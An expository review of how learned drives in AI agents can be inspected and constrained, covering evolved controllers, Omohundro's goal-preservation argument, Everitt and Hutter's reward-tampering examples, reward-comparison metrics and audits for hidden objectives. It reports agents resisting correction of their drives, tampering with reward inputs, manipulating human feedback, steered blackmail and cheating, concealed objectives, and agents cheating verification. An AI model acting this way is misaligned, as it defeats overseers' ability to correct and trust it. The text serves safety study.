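In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues for drives that keep adapting. People currently write most of the rules that determine when a language-model agent starts, retries and stops. Shkolnikov proposes handing part of this job to a learned component called the id, which would prioritize the system's current pursuits. A language model, called the ego, would determine how to carry them out. The September 2026 preprint tests whether useful direction can arise in a controller far too small to reason, but it doesn't test the id and ego together.

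A simulated body moves around a virtual Petri dish that contains two sources, one of which holds food. Its sensors measure the direction and strength of a short-range field around each source and of a long-range field centred on an estimate of the food's position. A weak built-in force pulls the body towards that estimate, and a controller adds another force. In the worlds where sensing matters, the controller is linear and has twenty adjustable parameters.

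The controller receives no reward, score or description of a task. It runs the body for a limited lifetime, and the clock that measures this lifetime drains twenty times more slowly near food. When time runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body, which keeps its position and momentum. If a controller spends a fraction p of its time near food, its clock drains at an average rate of

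(1 − p) + p/20 = 1 − 0.95p

and it lasts 1/(1 − 0.95p) times as long as a controller that never gets there. With p = 0.4 it lasts 1.6 times as long, and with p = 0.8 it lasts 4.2 times as long. A controller that lasts longer has more chances to leave copies, so its lineage tends to spread.

Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages, ran for 100 controller lifetimes and used three random seeds. Shkolnikov measured occupancy, the share of time the population spent near food during the last 20 lifetimes.

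In World 1, the estimate is good enough for the built-in force to bring the body close to the moving food. The sensors would have allowed precise steering from there, but selection favoured an almost constant backward push. The body's heading updates only above a certain speed, and the push keeps the body below that speed. Because the heading stays fixed, the backward push always points the same way in the dish. The push and the built-in force together hold the body just inside the food region. A constant force that used no sensor input produced the same improvement.

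Selection seems to have favored the push because it was easier to reach by mutation than steering was. The preprint's section on risks says instead that the push prolonged persistence more effectively than steering would have, but a hand-built steering controller did better in the experiment.

World 2 makes the estimate stale, so that the same trick no longer works:

| Controller | Occupancy in World 2 |
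|---|---|
| Starting population | 0.034 |
| Best constant push | 0.405 |
| Hand-built, with sensors | 0.674 |
| Selected populations, three seeds | 0.684, 0.740, 0.856 |

Populations whose lifetimes didn't depend on food stayed below 0.405. Removing the signal for the food's direction sharply reduced the selected populations' occupancy, so they had learned to use that signal. But the two reference values are less demanding than they look. The best constant push was only the best on a grid, and a controller without sensors might do better by varying its push over time. The weakest of the three seeds beat the hand-built controller by only 0.01.

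In World 3, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right of the food signal at lifetime 50, after populations had learned to follow it. Frozen populations kept turning the wrong way, and their occupancy fell below 0.01. Populations that kept mutating also collapsed at first. Those whose mutation size could also evolve then recovered to an occupancy above 0.405 in all three seeds, as the typical weight on the food's direction changed sign. With one fixed mutation size, occupancy stayed near zero in every run, and with another it reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048.

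In a second test, the food moved to the other source. Populations with evolving mutation sizes reached occupancies of 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715, compared with 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for the frozen ones. After many smaller changes, such as a different motor strength or food size, the old controllers often still worked well, so freezing them would have done little harm.

All lineages in a run share a world and a stream of random numbers, so each condition provides three independent results rather than 2,048. Shkolnikov acknowledges that this is too few for conventional significance tests. After the sensor reversal, the gap between the frozen populations and those with evolving mutation sizes is still large enough to be convincing, but the differences between ways of adapting are too small to be convincing.

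### Did the experiment learn a drive?

Shkolnikov defines a drive broadly, as the influence that determines whether current behaviour continues, stops or changes. The controllers acquired a drive by that definition, but not if a drive is a pressure that an agent computes from its needs, because they have no needs. The clock is the closest thing to a need, since it runs down with time and food slows it. But no controller receives the clock's level as input, so the level never affects what the body does. The twenty numbers turn sensor readings directly into forces, which makes them a policy.

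The broader reading has some support. When the food moved, the adapting populations began to favour a different source, and a change in what an agent approaches looks like a change in what it pursues. But this controller is so simple that nothing in it separates wanting the food from turning towards it.

Replacing every controller with a random one would help to distinguish the policy from the drive. The population would probably find its way back to the food, because food would still slow the clock. Shkolnikov wrote that rule by hand and kept it the same in all three worlds. If that rule is the drive, then the drive never changed, although the policy, which is the twenty numbers, did.

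The experiment shows that a frozen policy can become obsolete and that continued selection can repair it, but not whether drives must also adapt. An ordinary reinforcement learner with a fixed reward for reaching food could relearn which way to turn after the sensor reversal. Its drive would become obsolete only if it instead rewarded closeness to one source and the food then moved to the other.

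### An inherited drive with learned actions

A much older simulation separates the drive from the policy. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their 1991 algorithm gives each simulated organism two neural networks. According to Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, evolution sets the initial weights of both. The action network determines the organism's actions and keeps learning throughout its life. The evaluation network guides that learning and stays fixed until the organism dies.

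The evaluation network acts as a drive that stays fixed during each organism's life but changes over generations. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They describe an effect called shielding, which shows how an inherited drive can drift. Over many generations, evolution can build useful learned actions into the networks organisms are born with, a form of the Baldwin effect. Once the inborn actions are good, a faulty evaluation network does little harm, so selection no longer removes its faults. Something similar could happen in an engineered system. A well-trained policy could keep producing good behaviour after the drive underneath had become faulty, so good behaviour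 is weak evidence that the drive is still sound.

*Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) describes a later simulation with the same division. Genes fix a reinforcement module, which trains an action module while the agent moves around. Offspring can inherit a flaw in the reinforcement module, but they don't inherit anything their parents learned, including bad habits.

Evolution may also never finish adjusting the drive. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when many agents evolve together, each is part of the others' environment. As the others change their behaviour, the best reward for an agent to inherit changes too, so the inherited reward has no clear point at which to settle. They avoid this by giving agents a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of the genes they carry, including copies in relatives. In two simple worlds, their agents survived and reproduced better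 than agents from a strong evolutionary algorithm. But this reward has to come from the simulation, which can track which agents share which genes. Designers of deployed systems seldom have such a direct measure of their outer goal.

### Why an agent might protect its drive

None of these agents could foresee a change in its drive. An agent that can foresee such a change and affect whether it happens may have a reason to prevent it.

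Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. (The "drives" of the title are tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them, not internal quantities such as hunger.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

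1. The agent chooses the plan that scores best by its present utility function.
2. Its later actions will follow whatever utility function it has by then.
3. If the function changes, those later actions will usually achieve less by the present one.
4. A plan that preserves the function will therefore usually score better than a plan that lets it change.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. That would be worse for its original goal than neglecting them.

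The same talk lists three exceptions. An agent might value having a different utility function, for instance if its utility is how long its stored function equals zero. It might delete parts of the function it never expects to use, if storing them takes a lot of resources. Or it might add a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms itself, and show this desire to a rival as a deterrent. Omohundro regards the first two as unlikely in practice and finds the third more interesting.

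The argument applies only to agents that can predict how a change in their goals would affect their later behaviour, so it doesn't apply to Shkolnikov's controllers, which can't predict anything.

### One decision scored by two drives

Everitt and Hutter use a small grid world to show how the way an agent judges the future affects what it chooses. The following calculation simplifies their example by counting only what is in a goal area at the end. The agent can push two rocks and one diamond into the area. Its designer wants diamonds and no rocks, but by mistake the drive gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on a tile that changes the number for diamonds to +1, so that everything it delivers earns a reward.

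| First move | What the agent then delivers | Score by its current drive | Score by its future drive | Score by the designer's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the tile | Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user | One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step on the tile | Two rocks and the diamond | 1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that scores each future by the drive it will have at that point steps on the tile because doing so gives it a drive that is easier to satisfy. An agent that scores every future by its current drive avoids both the user and the tile, so it keeps its drive, including the designer's mistake. Neither agent has a reason to visit the user, the only move that serves the designer's goal.

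Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that plans as if its current drive will control all its later actions, even when this is false. It calculates that every first move leads to two rocks and a score of 2, so it has no reason to go out of its way to avoid the user or to reach the tile. If the direct route passes the user, the user corrects the drive and the agent collects the diamond.

An agent that is indifferent to changes in its drive also won't guard it against accidental damage. Everitt and Hutter think the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. An agent may behave like either design without explicitly reasoning about its drive. They cite analyses suggesting that some versions of the learning algorithm SARSA naturally take the effects of future changes into account, while Q-learning may ignore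 them.

For an agent that takes future changes into account, protecting the drive is the only incentive under three conditions:

- The drive affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- Changes to the drive reveal nothing about what will happen next.
- The drive scores states of the world, and not the agent's future drives.

Omohundro's exceptions violate these conditions. If a rival can see an agent's desire for revenge, that desire affects the rival directly, and a utility function about its own stored value scores something other than the rest of the world. Everitt and Hutter's method can prove that an agent lacks a certain incentive but not that it has one.

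### Bypassing the drive

Everitt and Hutter distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. In an agent with needs, the function includes the weights and set points, and its input is the current level of each need. Setting the weight of hunger to zero would change the function, but setting the level to zero, as the reset action in Metoyer's experiments did for other needs, changes only the input.

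An agent that refuses every change to its drive can still tamper with what the drive measures. Suppose the drive counts the rocks in the agent's camera image, and the agent can stick pictures of rocks over four squares of the view. Its current drive gives this future a score of 4, compared with 2 for delivering the real rocks. Omohundro makes the same point with a chess robot that keeps its number of wins in a register. If the utility function is the number in the register, the robot can increase the number without playing.

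Everitt and Hutter discuss one remedy, which is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that knows it is looking at pictures would then get no reward for them. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no incentive to corrupt the model that produces them.

For some needs, it isn't clear what the belief would be about. A robot's hunger can refer to its battery's charge, so a false gauge reading would not satisfy it. Metoyer's need to grasp was only a number that grew until the agent picked something up. The designer would first have to decide what fact about the world that number should track.

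If a drive adapts to feedback, the agent can tamper with the feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains that when an agent learns its reward from a person and maximises it at the same time, it can optimise the person's feedback too, so it could manipulate the person into teaching it a reward that is easy to get. Even a small change to the environment can make a learning process vulnerable to this manipulation.

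Everitt and Hutter consider learning processes whose expected result is the same whatever the agent does. For example, an agent could treat the designer's goal as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the world of rocks and diamonds, such an agent would go to the user as soon as possible if it knew it could trust the correction. But if it has the wrong model of how corrections relate to the goal, it may dismiss a valid correction. It could also seek information too aggressively, for instance by interrogating the user.

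Selection could favour tampering even when no agent plans it. For example, if a mutation let one of Shkolnikov's controllers slow its clock while away from food, that controller's lineage would spread. Shkolnikov leaves open whether the analysis of reward tampering applies to such cases. Shkolnikov also warns that adaptation could remove safe behaviour from a larger system if breaking a safety constraint helped the system persist, and classes this risk as implied by the experiment but not directly tested.

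## How learned drives can be inspected

People can correct a drive that was faulty from the start, or has drifted since release, only if they notice the problem. How much an inspector can find depends on the form of the drive. Some learned drives are a few named numbers, while others are readable code or the weights of a neural network. A language model can also behave as if it had motives, even though its designers gave it no drive variables.

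### Reading the numbers

When a drive has a known formula, its parameters show which events give reward, how much and how often. For example, a little arithmetic on the parameters that Metoyer's CMA-ES search selected shows, without any training, that the first drop in an episode earns more than any other event and that later drops earn nothing.

Any sum of an agent's rewards has to include losses as well as gains, because an agent loses at least as much reward while a need grows back as it earns by relieving the need again.

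Predicting what agents will do under a drive is much harder, even when the drive is very simple. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and a 4 × 4 version of the hungry-thirsty domain. The participants saw two reward functions at a time and chose the one that better fitted an expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes. The researchers then used three learning algorithms to check which reward produced better agents. When participants had only the reward functions and the ranked recordings, they picked the better reward 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing.

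The parameters also don't show what goal an agent will acquire. A designer can get a better idea of the goal by training a separate value function for each need, which forecasts how much a plan will satisfy that need. If a robot gives a plan a value of 5, the forecasts might show that 4 points come from curiosity and 1 from approval. The inspector then knows which need makes the plan attractive, even without understanding the plan. But the forecasts cover only the needs someone chose to track, and they can be out of date.

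### Reading code, and the trouble with names

An inspector can read a reward program to see which inputs the reward can depend on, and run it on invented situations to see what reward it returns. Both methods are less useful for a program like FAST, which contains a network that keeps learning.

The names in the code are a poor guide to an agent's drives. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and treating the name as an achievement. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the passage and argues that the field is still full of such "wishful mnemonics". *wishful mnemonics* (2023) discusses a longer version of the passage, in which McDermott recommends a meaningless name like "G0034", so that the programmer has to convince people by what the code does.

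If an engineer renames a variable from "curiosity" to "G0034", the agent behaves the same way, so the original name was not evidence that the agent is curious. Mitchell adds that researchers also name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. A high score on a "curiosity test" is therefore not evidence of curiosity either, until someone has looked at what the test requires.

### Testing whether a variable deserves its name

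A variable called "curiosity" earns the name if changing it changes the agent's choices in the way that curiosity should. For an agent whose policy receives the variable as an input, the test goes like this:

1. Stop all learning, so that the agent can't change during the test.
2. Offer a choice between a familiar room and an unfamiliar one that give the same task reward. Restore the same observations and memory before every trial.
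3. Set the variable to several levels within the range it reached in training, and record how often the agent picks each room.
4. Repeat the procedure with choices that curiosity should not affect, such as one between two equally familiar rooms.

| What happens as the level rises | What the variable probably is |
|---|---|
| The agent picks the unfamiliar room more often, and its other choices stay the same | Curiosity |
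| The agent acts faster or more randomly in every test | General arousal |
| The agent goes left more often, whatever is there | A movement bias |
| Nothing changes | A readout, or a variable that acts only through reward |

The test can also measure how strongly the variable influences the agent's choice. The experimenter adds task reward to the familiar room until the agent picks both rooms equally often. If this takes 0.2 at one level of the variable and 0.6 at a higher level, the variable's influence is worth three times as much task reward at the higher level. Because the experimenter sets the level, they can separate a need's weight from its level, which they couldn't do by only watching the agent.

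Many drives affect the agent only through training, which is why the bottom row of the table matters. If the variable is not an input to the policy, changing its level after training has no effect on a frozen policy, even if the variable shaped everything the agent learned. The experimenter then has to train new agents with different weights on the variable and compare their choices. A reward's effects can differ between learning algorithms, so this version of the test needs more than one algorithm as well as several seeds.

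Passing the test shows what the variable does in the situations tested. The variable could still have a different effect elsewhere, for instance if the agent's "curiosity" about rooms is unrelated to its interest in objects.

### Different numbers, same drive

Inspectors often want to compare two drives, such as the results of two searches or an adapting drive before and after a month of use. Comparing the numbers directly can mislead, because very different reward functions can favour exactly the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two rewards as equivalent if

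R_B(s, a, s') = λ · R_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step, a is the action and s' is the state after the step. Multiplying by any positive number λ or adding the last two terms, which are a shaping reward, doesn't change the best policy. If the agent runs forever, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent starts.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes these differences before comparing. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

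C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ]

The capital letters S, A and S' stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E takes the average over them. If shaping makes every step out of some state look better, the average reward from that state rises too, and the subtraction cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, and the distance is

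D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. (Because two different functions can have a distance of 0, mathematicians call it a pseudometric, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.)

A robot that moves between a hall and a charger makes a small example. Reward A pays 1 for every step that ends at the charger. Reward B is a homeostatic reward for a drive that is 4 in the hall and 0 at the charger, so it pays 4 for arriving, −4 for leaving and nothing for staying. Reward C pays 1 for every change of place. With γ = 0.5 and all four steps equally likely, the calculation gives:

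| Step | A | B | C | Standard form of A | Standard form of B | Standard form of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Hall to charger | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Charger to hall | 0 | −4 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Charger to charger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

For B's step from hall to charger, the average reward from the charger is −2, the average from the hall is 2 and the overall average is 0. The step's value in standard form is therefore 4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0 = 1. The standard form of B is twice that of A, so the distance between them is 0. Under both rewards, it is best to go to the charger and stay there. The correlation between A and C is 0, so the distance between them is about 0.71, although their raw numbers agree on two of the four steps.

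EPIC can also reveal differences between rewards that don't show in an agent's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. An agent that can reach A goes there under either reward, so watching it would not reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent with the learned reward goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

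### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for R_B when R_A is the true reward:

loss ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the rewards in the sample. K is at least 1, and it grows if the sample contains too few of the steps that the best policies take. The limit is loose. If every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200, but the limit already reaches 200 at a distance of 0.125.

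The choice of sample can make a bad reward look good. To show this, the researchers built a reward called Mirage for a task in which an agent has to get around a wall. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on steps from an agent that moved at random, smaller than the 0.036 and 0.069 of two learned rewards that worked well. Yet agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. When the sample also included steps from an expert, it covered the spot more often, and the distance rose to 0.397.

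Later papers found further problems with EPIC. Its standard form averages over random pairs of states, including jumps the agent could never make. Gleave and colleagues consider this useful, since such steps might become possible after deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a reward network's outputs for these jumps may be inaccurate because it wasn't trained on them. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, so a small distance between two rewards doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The distance can be small because the rewards agree on large values that don't affect behaviour in a particular world, even if they disagree on smaller values that do.

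EPIC leaves out differences between rewards that don't matter to a perfect learner, but those differences can matter a great deal to a limited one. For example, EPIC would put two of the rewards in Singh and colleagues' box experiment at distance 0 because they differ only by a constant, although agents did much better with one of them. A large distance from the outer goal isn't necessarily a fault, because a useful drive often differs from the goal it serves. EPIC is therefore more useful for checking whether two drives favour different behaviour than for deciding which is better.

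### Comparing a drive with a person's ranking

EPIC needs a second reward function to compare with, and often nobody can write one down. Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 paper introduces a measure that needs only a person's ranking of recorded behaviour, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The reward function ranks the same recordings by their discounted totals, and the coefficient is Kendall's τ with a correction for ties:

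σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) )

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a reward for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes one time in ten then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs these four options form, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The comparison also shows that the reward's penalty for crashes is too small.

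In the hungry-thirsty study, participants who saw the coefficient for each reward picked the better one 93% of the time, compared with 65% without it. A plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%. Participants also found the task easier. However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the outer goal, the same measure they used to judge the trained agents, rather than getting it from a person. The result shows that people can use the coefficient well when the ranking is right, but not how well it works with the inconsistent rankings that people actually give.

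Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) followed up with human judgements and a harder problem in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which an agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips and marked the better landing in each. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights, while the other five saw only the total reward of each clip. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group. With so few people, and standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

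The work was still slow, taking an average of 44 changes per person with the coefficient and 50 without it. The 2026 paper therefore also develops a version of the coefficient that a gradient method can maximise directly. Once a search has used a set of rankings to maximise the coefficient, a high score on that set is no longer an independent check, so an inspector would need new recordings.

Agents can sometimes learn well from a drive with a low coefficient. Without discounting, for example, an episode's total homeostatic reward doesn't depend on how hungry the agent was between the start and the end, so the reward may rank episodes very differently than a person would. It might still be very helpful to an agent learning where the food is.

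### Looking inside a reward network

A neural network's weights are unlabeled, but an inspector can find out which inputs its output depends on. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, one of the first attempts at this, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward in small grid worlds and Atari games, then examined how the networks made their predictions.

In one grid world, a goal block appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching and covering it. The network's input was a pair of images, one from before each step and one from after. The researchers made a saliency map by computing how much a change in each pixel would change the network's output. The map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image, even though the true rule uses the first image to locate the goal.

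They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. Since the agent hides the goal when it stands on it, the network could output 1 whenever it saw no goal. To check, they gave it images that would never occur in the game:

| Invented situation | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | Negative |

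The guess was right, but agents trained in a world with two goals did about as well with the faulty reward as with the true one. The network's output was near 0 when the agent stood on a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if some object could remove all the goals, because the agent would then seek out that object.

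The Atari experiments had a similar result. In Seaquest, the network relied on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the network relied on the ball instead. Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, yet agents could still learn reasonably well from it. Saliency maps can therefore show which inputs affect the reward, but not whether a change in the reward will affect what agents do.

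Many of these irrelevant changes come from scaling and shaping. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) proposes replacing a learned reward with a simpler equivalent before anyone looks at it. In the charger example, this could mean showing an inspector reward A instead of reward B. The method simplified complicated learned rewards in mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The inspector should keep the original reward too, since the shaping that makes it hard to read may also help a limited agent learn.

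More recent work examines the much larger reward models that developers use to train chat assistants. In 2025, Brian Christian and colleagues had ten of these models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently, and the wording of the question also affected the rankings. The study used the method of invented inputs on a far larger scale, but one-token answers are very different from the full replies that these models normally score.

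### Motives inside a language model

A language model has no list of needs that researchers can read, so they have to find out whether anything inside it plays a similar role. They usually start by averaging the model's internal activity over each of two kinds of text. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers can then do an intervention test by strengthening or weakening the activity along that direction while the model is running.

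In 2025, a group working with Anthropic compared the activity of two small open models when a prompt told each model to show a trait, such as sycophancy or "evil", and when a prompt told it not to. Adding the difference to the model's activity during ordinary conversations produced the trait without any such prompt. Large interventions can damage a model's general abilities, so it is important to check whether damage explains a change in its choices.

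In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported finding a closer match to a motivational variable in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the form of directions for emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "calm". Strengthening "desperate" made the model more likely to blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on coding tasks it couldn't solve honestly, while strengthening "calm" made both less likely. Other directions changed which of two activities the model preferred.

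These directions influence the model's behavior in ways that broadly fit their names. According to the researchers, they mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text at hand, which may belong to a character in a story. They are not needs in the sense used here, because they don't keep a record of the model's own condition that builds up with neglect and falls with relief. "Desperate" may be closer to a modulator, since it seems to affect how far the model will go to achieve a goal it already has.

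Another approach is to recover the model's priorities as a whole. Developers sometimes train a model on a constitution, a document that sets out the values the model should have and which of them come first. The model may not adopt those priorities, because several sets of motives can fit the same training. Under a proposal called inverse constitution learning, researchers would use the model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct the constitution it actually follows.

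The main task would be to find the order of a model's priorities. For example, if a model is usually helpful but refuses to cause harm, researchers would try to predict how serious the harm must be before it stops helping. They would need prompts in which two legitimate principles conflict, since ordinary requests rarely force the model to choose. This is a research programme, not yet a working method. Its proponents also warn that a written list of values may leave out much of what matters, just as a list of a novelist's habits would not let anyone reproduce their style.

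### When the visible needs are not the real motive

An agent with explicit needs could also have motives that its need variables don't record. Mikeda and Goertzel warn that a system built on their own design might learn to simulate compliance while optimising some latent objective. They respond by keeping the need levels, actions, confidence estimates and governor's limits open to audit.

An audit of those records may not be enough. In their design, a language model helps suggest what the agent could do next. If the model tends to suggest replies that keep the user talking, conversations could grow longer while the agent's needs stay within their target bands and every log entry looks normal.

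Engineers could get better evidence by intervening on the agent's needs and circumstances. Suppose the agent chooses to empathise in 90% of conversations where its need for nurturing is high. Engineers could replay the same conversations with the need held at its target. If the agent still empathised in 85% of them, the visible need would explain very little of its behaviour. They could then hold all the visible needs constant and vary other things one at a time, such as whether the agent has reason to think anyone will read the log. If its choices changed with one of these, something outside the need variables would be affecting them.

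An apparent hidden goal could instead be a habit. To tell them apart, the engineers could change what the action achieves and make sure the agent has the information to notice. If empathising no longer keeps users talking and the agent switches to another tactic that does, a goal is the better explanation. If it keeps empathising, a habit is more likely.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors can find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models that developers use for training, and to avoid admitting this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams had two advantages that real auditors might lack.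 They knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents describing the flaws.

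## How learned drives can be constrained

Designers can limit a drive in advance, whereas inspection can only find faults in a drive that already exists. They can restrict what the drive rewards, how large those rewards can be, how fast the drive can change and what the agent is allowed to do.

### A closed list of needs and events

In Metoyer's search, a drive could reward only four types of event, whatever numbers the search returned. The formula also limits how much any drive in the search space can pay, and a designer can work out this limit before the search begins. Since the rewards telescope, Metoyer shows that an episode's total can't exceed

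V(h₀) − Σ min(w_k, 0)

where V(h₀) is the starting drive and w_k is the weight of need k. A need that starts at 0.5 can pay at most 0.25 if its weight is 1. If its weight is −1, it can pay 0.75, because the agent then profits when the need rises from 0.5 to 1. Four needs can therefore pay up to 3 in total, or up to 1 if the designer forbids negative weights. Solving a task earns slightly less than 1, so a designer who wants the task to matter more than the needs should also limit the sum of the weights. With no negative weights and a sum of at most 2, the needs can pay no more than 0.5.

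This guarantee holds for every drive the search could return, even those nobody has examined. It follows from the formula and from keeping every need between 0 and 1, so it holds even if the code for detecting events makes mistakes. But it covers only the amount of reward, not what agents learn to do. For example, the drive that failed when Metoyer added a reset could give at most 0.64 reward per episode.

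A closed list can also leave out something useful. Metoyer's search could find drives that reward changes to any door, but not drives that reward opening the locked door in particular. This may be why its drives did worse than the hand-written one on the new task. An allowed input can also serve as a proxy for a forbidden one. If a chat agent's drive may not depend on the user's approval but may depend on the length of the conversation, a search can still produce a drive to keep people talking.

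### Proofs about generated code

A validator like InterEvolve's can restrict code written by a search to a list of allowed inputs. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proving properties of whole programs that contain language models. It builds agents for tasks and doesn't learn drives, but a similar method could apply to reward programs.

The user first writes a contract, which states what must be true of every output for every valid input. For example, a customer-service agent must never issue a refund that the company's policy forbids. The system then builds the agent in four stages:

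1. A planner, which is itself a language model, proposes the model calls the agent will need and gives each one its own contract.
2. The planner writes a program that uses these calls.
3. A verifier checks whether the program must meet the user's contract as long as each call meets its own. If the proof fails, the planner receives the error and tries again.
4. Training adjusts the models inside the program so that the agent does its task better.

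Training can't invalidate the proof because a wrapper enforces the contract on each model call. The wrapper samples an output, checks it against the contract and samples again if the output fails. If no sample passes, the wrapper returns a fallback output that the verifier has already approved. The contract therefore holds for every valid input, whatever the model's weights.

In tests on four kinds of task, the agents never violated a contract and did better than earlier systems. On one benchmark, for example, they produced correct proofs for 97.0% of the programs, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this partly to the contracts, which remove bad programs from the search.

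A contract for a reward program might require every reward to lie between −1 and 1, with 0 as the fallback. This would be easy to check, but a program that returns 1 on each of 640 steps would satisfy it and give a total reward of 640. Limiting the total would require a contract that covers the whole episode.

The guarantee also assumes that the checkers, which the user supplies, are correct. Banerjee and colleagues cite a case in which agents cheated at program verification by altering the program they had to verify, and checkers that compared text didn't detect the change. For a requirement such as "this drive benefits the user", nobody has a reliable checker. The designer can only include the requirement in the score that the search maximises, and the proof doesn't cover the score.

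A program can also meet its contract and still be useless. Banerjee and colleagues report that many compliant programs got very low scores. A reward program that always returned the fallback value of 0 would be an extreme case.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer may want a drive to speed up learning without changing what the agent should ultimately do. Potential-based shaping guarantees this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which can be any bounded function of the state, and adds this reward to the task reward:

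F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are best. For an agent that runs forever, the added rewards come to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = Σ γ^(t+1) Φ(s_{t+1}) − Σ γ^t Φ(s_t) = −Φ(s_0)

The two sums cancel except for the potential of the starting state. The agent can't affect where it starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

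For example, suppose the potential is 1 while the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key gives a reward of γ. Dropping it on the next step gives a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to γ, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the cycle. If the designer instead gave a reward of 1 for each pickup and no penalty for a drop, the agent would gain reward from every cycle.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other added reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of earlier shaping methods to rewards without this form.

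### When homeostatic reward has this form

Homeostatic reward differs from a shaping reward by a small penalty on the drive at every step, unless γ is 1. To get the guarantee, the designer has to remove this penalty by changing the reward to V(h) − γV(h'), and treat the need levels as part of the state. The potential is then −V, the negative of the drive.

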